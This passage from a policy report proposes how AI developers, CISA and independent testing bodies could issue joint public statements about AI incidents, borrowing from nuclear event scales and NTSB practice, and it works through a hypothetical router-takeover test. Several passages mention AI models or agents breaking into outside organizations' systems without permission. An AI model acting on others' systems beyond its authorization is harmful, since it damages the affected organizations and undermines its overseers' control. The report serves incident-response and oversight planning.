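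The International Atomic Energy Agency and the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency introduced a common scale for nuclear events in 1990. It runs from 1 to 7, and each level is roughly ten times as severe as the one below. Officials in the country where an event happened rate it by considering harm to people and the environment, damage inside the plant, and the failure of safety layers. A near-miss that harms nobody can still reach level 3 if enough safety layers failed.

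Fukushima showed the weakness of letting a country rate its own accident during a crisis. Japan rated the accident level 4 on the International Nuclear Event Scale on March 12, 2011. France's nuclear regulator suggested level 6 in mid-March, but Japan raised its rating only to 5 on March 18. It then raised the rating to 7, the level of Chernobyl, on April 12. The last increase reflected a new estimate of how much radiation had already escaped, but people could easily take it to mean that the plant was getting worse.

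The Atomic Energy Agency also warns against using the scale to choose emergency measures. A rating describes how serious an event is, and people living nearby need separate advice on whether to leave.

### Air accidents: one body speaks for the facts

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency, investigates civil air accidents in the United States. It lets the airline, the aircraft's manufacturer and the unions join an investigation as "parties" because they know the equipment. In return, they agree that only the NTSB will release information from the investigation.

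The NTSB usually publishes a preliminary report within about a month, which gives facts but no cause, and a final report a year or two later. Parties can submit proposed findings for the public record, and board members who disagree with the final report can publish dissents. The NTSB establishes what happened but can't ground aircraft. The Federal Aviation Administration does that and tells airlines what to do.

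A party that breaks the agreement can lose its place in the investigation. In 2018 the NTSB removed the carmaker Tesla from an investigation of a fatal crash because the company had released details on its own. Tesla said it had already decided to withdraw. The threat of removal works only if the company values access to the investigation, and an AI developer may value it less because it holds most of the evidence itself.

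### What would trigger a joint statement

The White House's reopening criteria of April 2020 failed partly because they were vague. An agreement on AI would need triggers that leave less room for interpretation. Two would cover the main cases of 2026:

- A developer or overseer learns that a model has broken into, or otherwise acted on, an outside organization's systems without permission.
- A developer or overseer is about to advise many organizations or people to change what they do because of what AI systems can now do.

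Developers would report near-misses to the government, but not every near-miss would lead to a public statement. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) defines a near-miss as an event that carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of becoming an incident, and developers may record many of them. Gretton and colleagues found that health officials seemed less expert when they warned of changes that never came, which is indirect evidence that frequent alarms about AI would reduce officials' credibility.

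### Who would answer which question

| Question | Who answers it |
|---|---|
| What did the model do? | The developer, until an independent investigator takes over |
| Is my organization affected? | The affected organization, using the developer's records |
| How dangerous is the new capability? | The developer and a public testing body, in separate assessments |
| What should people do? | One government agency in each country, such as CISA in the United States |
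| Will there be new rules? | Elected officials |

The third question should not be left to the developer alone. The best reason is the Deepwater Horizon spill, in which the first official estimate apparently came from BP. The CDC's testing guidance of August 2020 supports the separation in the last two rows, because elected officials who reject an agency's advice should do so under their own names.

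The evidence for having one agency give the instructions is weaker. Surveys link conflicting advice to lower trust, but they can't show that the conflict caused it. CISA's instructions to the public would be recommendations anyway, since it can issue binding orders only to federal civilian agencies.

### What the first statement would contain

The first statement would cover what the parties know, what they don't know, what people should do now, and when the next update will come. If most people don't need to do anything, it should say so. The UK's NCSC came closest to this in its statement on encryption.

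The CDC's crisis manual recommends almost the same contents, but the experiments on admitting uncertainty had mixed results, and none tested whether announcing the time of the next update helps. Giving a time still has practical value, because reporters and companies then know how long they have to wait and may be slower to guess in the meantime.

### A shared scale and a shared incident number

Under the October practices, each developer would set up its own severity scores, and the agencies list severity scoring as an area for future work. A common scale could follow the nuclear one by rating harm separately from failed safeguards. The false tip to the Philadelphia police would score low on harm but higher on failed safeguards, because Anthropic took 72 days to notice it.

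A capability jump needs a different severity scale, because nobody has been harmed yet. The scale should mainly reflect how many people need to act and how soon others could achieve the same jump. None of the experiments described earlier tested a severity scale, but New Zealand's alert levels suggest that each level should come with published instructions.

An incident number, like those assigned to software flaws, might help more than a score. If Irregular had assigned one number to its faulty test setup, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and Google could all have cited it, and readers would have known that the four announcements shared one main cause.

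### How the parties would publish disagreement

If the developer and the testing body disagree about how dangerous something is, the joint statement should give each side's estimate and a single set of instructions. German state premiers did something similar when they attached written dissents to their agreements with the Chancellor. Publishing only what everyone accepts is risky. The Deepwater Horizon flow estimates, for example, left out some experts' highest figures.

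Research has found that sources seem more credible when they agree that a question is uncertain than when they contradict each other. This offers some support for joint statements that explain a disagreement between developers and overseers, since these are closer to agreed uncertainty than competing press releases. But researchers haven't tested that format for AI.

Each body should also write down its estimate before it sees the other's, so that readers can count the joint statement as two opinions.

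### How they would announce changes

The publisher would date every new version, mark what changed, explain why, and keep the old versions available. The CDC did none of this when it rewrote its isolation advice in December 2021. Agencies and companies that have to apply the advice would get the new text a few hours early. Early access could have spared governors and shops some of the confusion of May 2021.

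The first statement would also warn readers that the advice may change and name the evidence that would change it. Experiments support this warning more directly than any other part of the agreement, though Gretton and colleagues did not test it on a message from a company that benefits from sounding reassuring.

### If one party refuses

A developer may refuse to sign a statement, or a White House may tell an agency not to. The agreement should set a deadline, after which the other parties publish what they have and name anyone who didn't sign. Software researchers have used this method for years, but there's no direct evidence of how the public reacts to it. Naming the missing party would at least prevent false claims of agreement like the one about the August 2020 testing guidance.

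### A hypothetical capability jump in its first 72 hours

Suppose a developer tests an unreleased model on 20 popular home routers, and the model takes over 14 of them without human help. No attack has occurred. The developer, CISA and a public testing body signed an agreement a year earlier and have practiced it twice.

| Hours since the test | What the parties do | What the public hears |
|---|---|---|
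| 0–6 | The developer repeats the test, then tells CISA and the testing body | Nothing |
| 6–24 | The developer sends the flaws to the router makers; CISA briefs its counterparts abroad | Nothing |
| 24–36 | The testing body reproduces 11 of the 14 takeovers; each side writes its own estimate of the danger | Nothing |
| 36 | A website reports that AI has "broken the internet" | Within two hours, a short notice: the test result is real, nobody knows of any attack, install updates, full statement at hour 48 |
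| 48 | The parties publish together | What they know and don't know, both estimates, what to do, next update at hour 72 |
| 72 | The developer finds that it had set up one router wrongly | A dated correction from 14 routers to 13; the advice stays the same |

The two sides disagree about timing. The developer thinks other groups will have a similar model in 12 months, and the testing body thinks they will in three. Ten of the 14 routers can get a repair within two months. The makers no longer support the other four, and it would take their owners about six months to replace them all. The rule from the encryption warnings, without the years of secrecy, becomes:

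a router is at risk if the months needed to fix or replace it > the months until attackers have the capability

| Routers | Months needed | At risk if attackers need 12 months | At risk if attackers need 3 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supported | 2 | No | No |
| Unsupported | 6 | No | Yes |

The disagreement therefore matters only to people with unsupported routers. CISA can tell everyone to turn on automatic updates and tell owners of unsupported routers to replace them within three months. If the developer turns out to be right, those owners will have bought a new router a few months early. If CISA instead relies on the developer's estimate and the testing body turns out to be right, the owners could be exposed for three months.

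The timetable is optimistic, because a testing body might need a week to reproduce the results. If it did, CISA would publish at hour 48 with only the developer's evidence and say that nobody had checked it. The check also isn't fully independent, because the testing body would be using the developer's model.

### Objections

The hardest objection to answer is the need for secrecy, because attackers can learn where to look from even the word "router". Officials could still agree in advance on a few things they will always disclose, such as who needs to act and whether a warning concerns a discovery that is already public. Project Zero's early notices are an example of this. An agency such as the NSA may also want to keep a flaw secret in order to use it, so it shouldn't decide alone what to withhold.

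Lawyers will worry that a candid statement could help someone sue the company. Hoefer notes that a report of what engineers knew, and when, is as useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor as to a safety researcher. The National Law Review advises companies to have their lawyers direct investigations where appropriate. This protects the company but may leave the public with less information.

In aviation, plaintiffs seeking damages can't use the NTSB's final report as evidence, but they can use the facts that investigators collected. NASA also runs a confidential system for reporting close calls, and pilots who report an unintentional violation to it within ten days can usually avoid a penalty. GovAI's trial of legal protection could work similarly. It should protect what companies report but leave them liable for what they did, so that victims can still recover damages.

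It is unclear whom the administration wants to protect from liability. Geller's *White House task force says companies deserve liability relief for AI-fueled cyberattacks* reports that the Super Intelligence Force discussed relief for companies that suffer AI-driven attacks. Shorouk News' *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني*, citing Bloomberg, says the aim was to get AI companies to report serious incidents, and that agencies should limit liability for 12 months.

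Companies or politicians could also use an agreement to control what the public hears. The federal center that tests AI models has stopped publishing its research, and its officials now report informally to a White House office, according to two former officials quoted in Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). Critics fear that the White House could alter or mute the center's findings. Supporters think the arrangement could bring the center more attention and money. Involving a testing body from a second country would make findings harder to suppress, as would requiring that each assessment be published unedited.

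An agreement on public statements cannot stop a president from speaking. In January 2025, the day after an airliner and an Army helicopter collided over Washington, President Trump suggested that diversity policies were partly to blame, though the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) had barely begun its investigation. The NTSB could still follow its own procedure and publish its findings because its rules and its duty to report already existed.

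Joint approval also takes time. Hugging Face published its notice within days partly because it didn't need anyone else's approval. An agreement could give each party two hours to comment and treat silence as consent, and regular drills would show whether two hours is enough. But according to MeriTalk, participants in a NIST workshop warned that AI agents may fail faster than people can respond. A developer that discovers its agent inside another organization's systems should therefore warn that organization immediately, without waiting for the joint statement.
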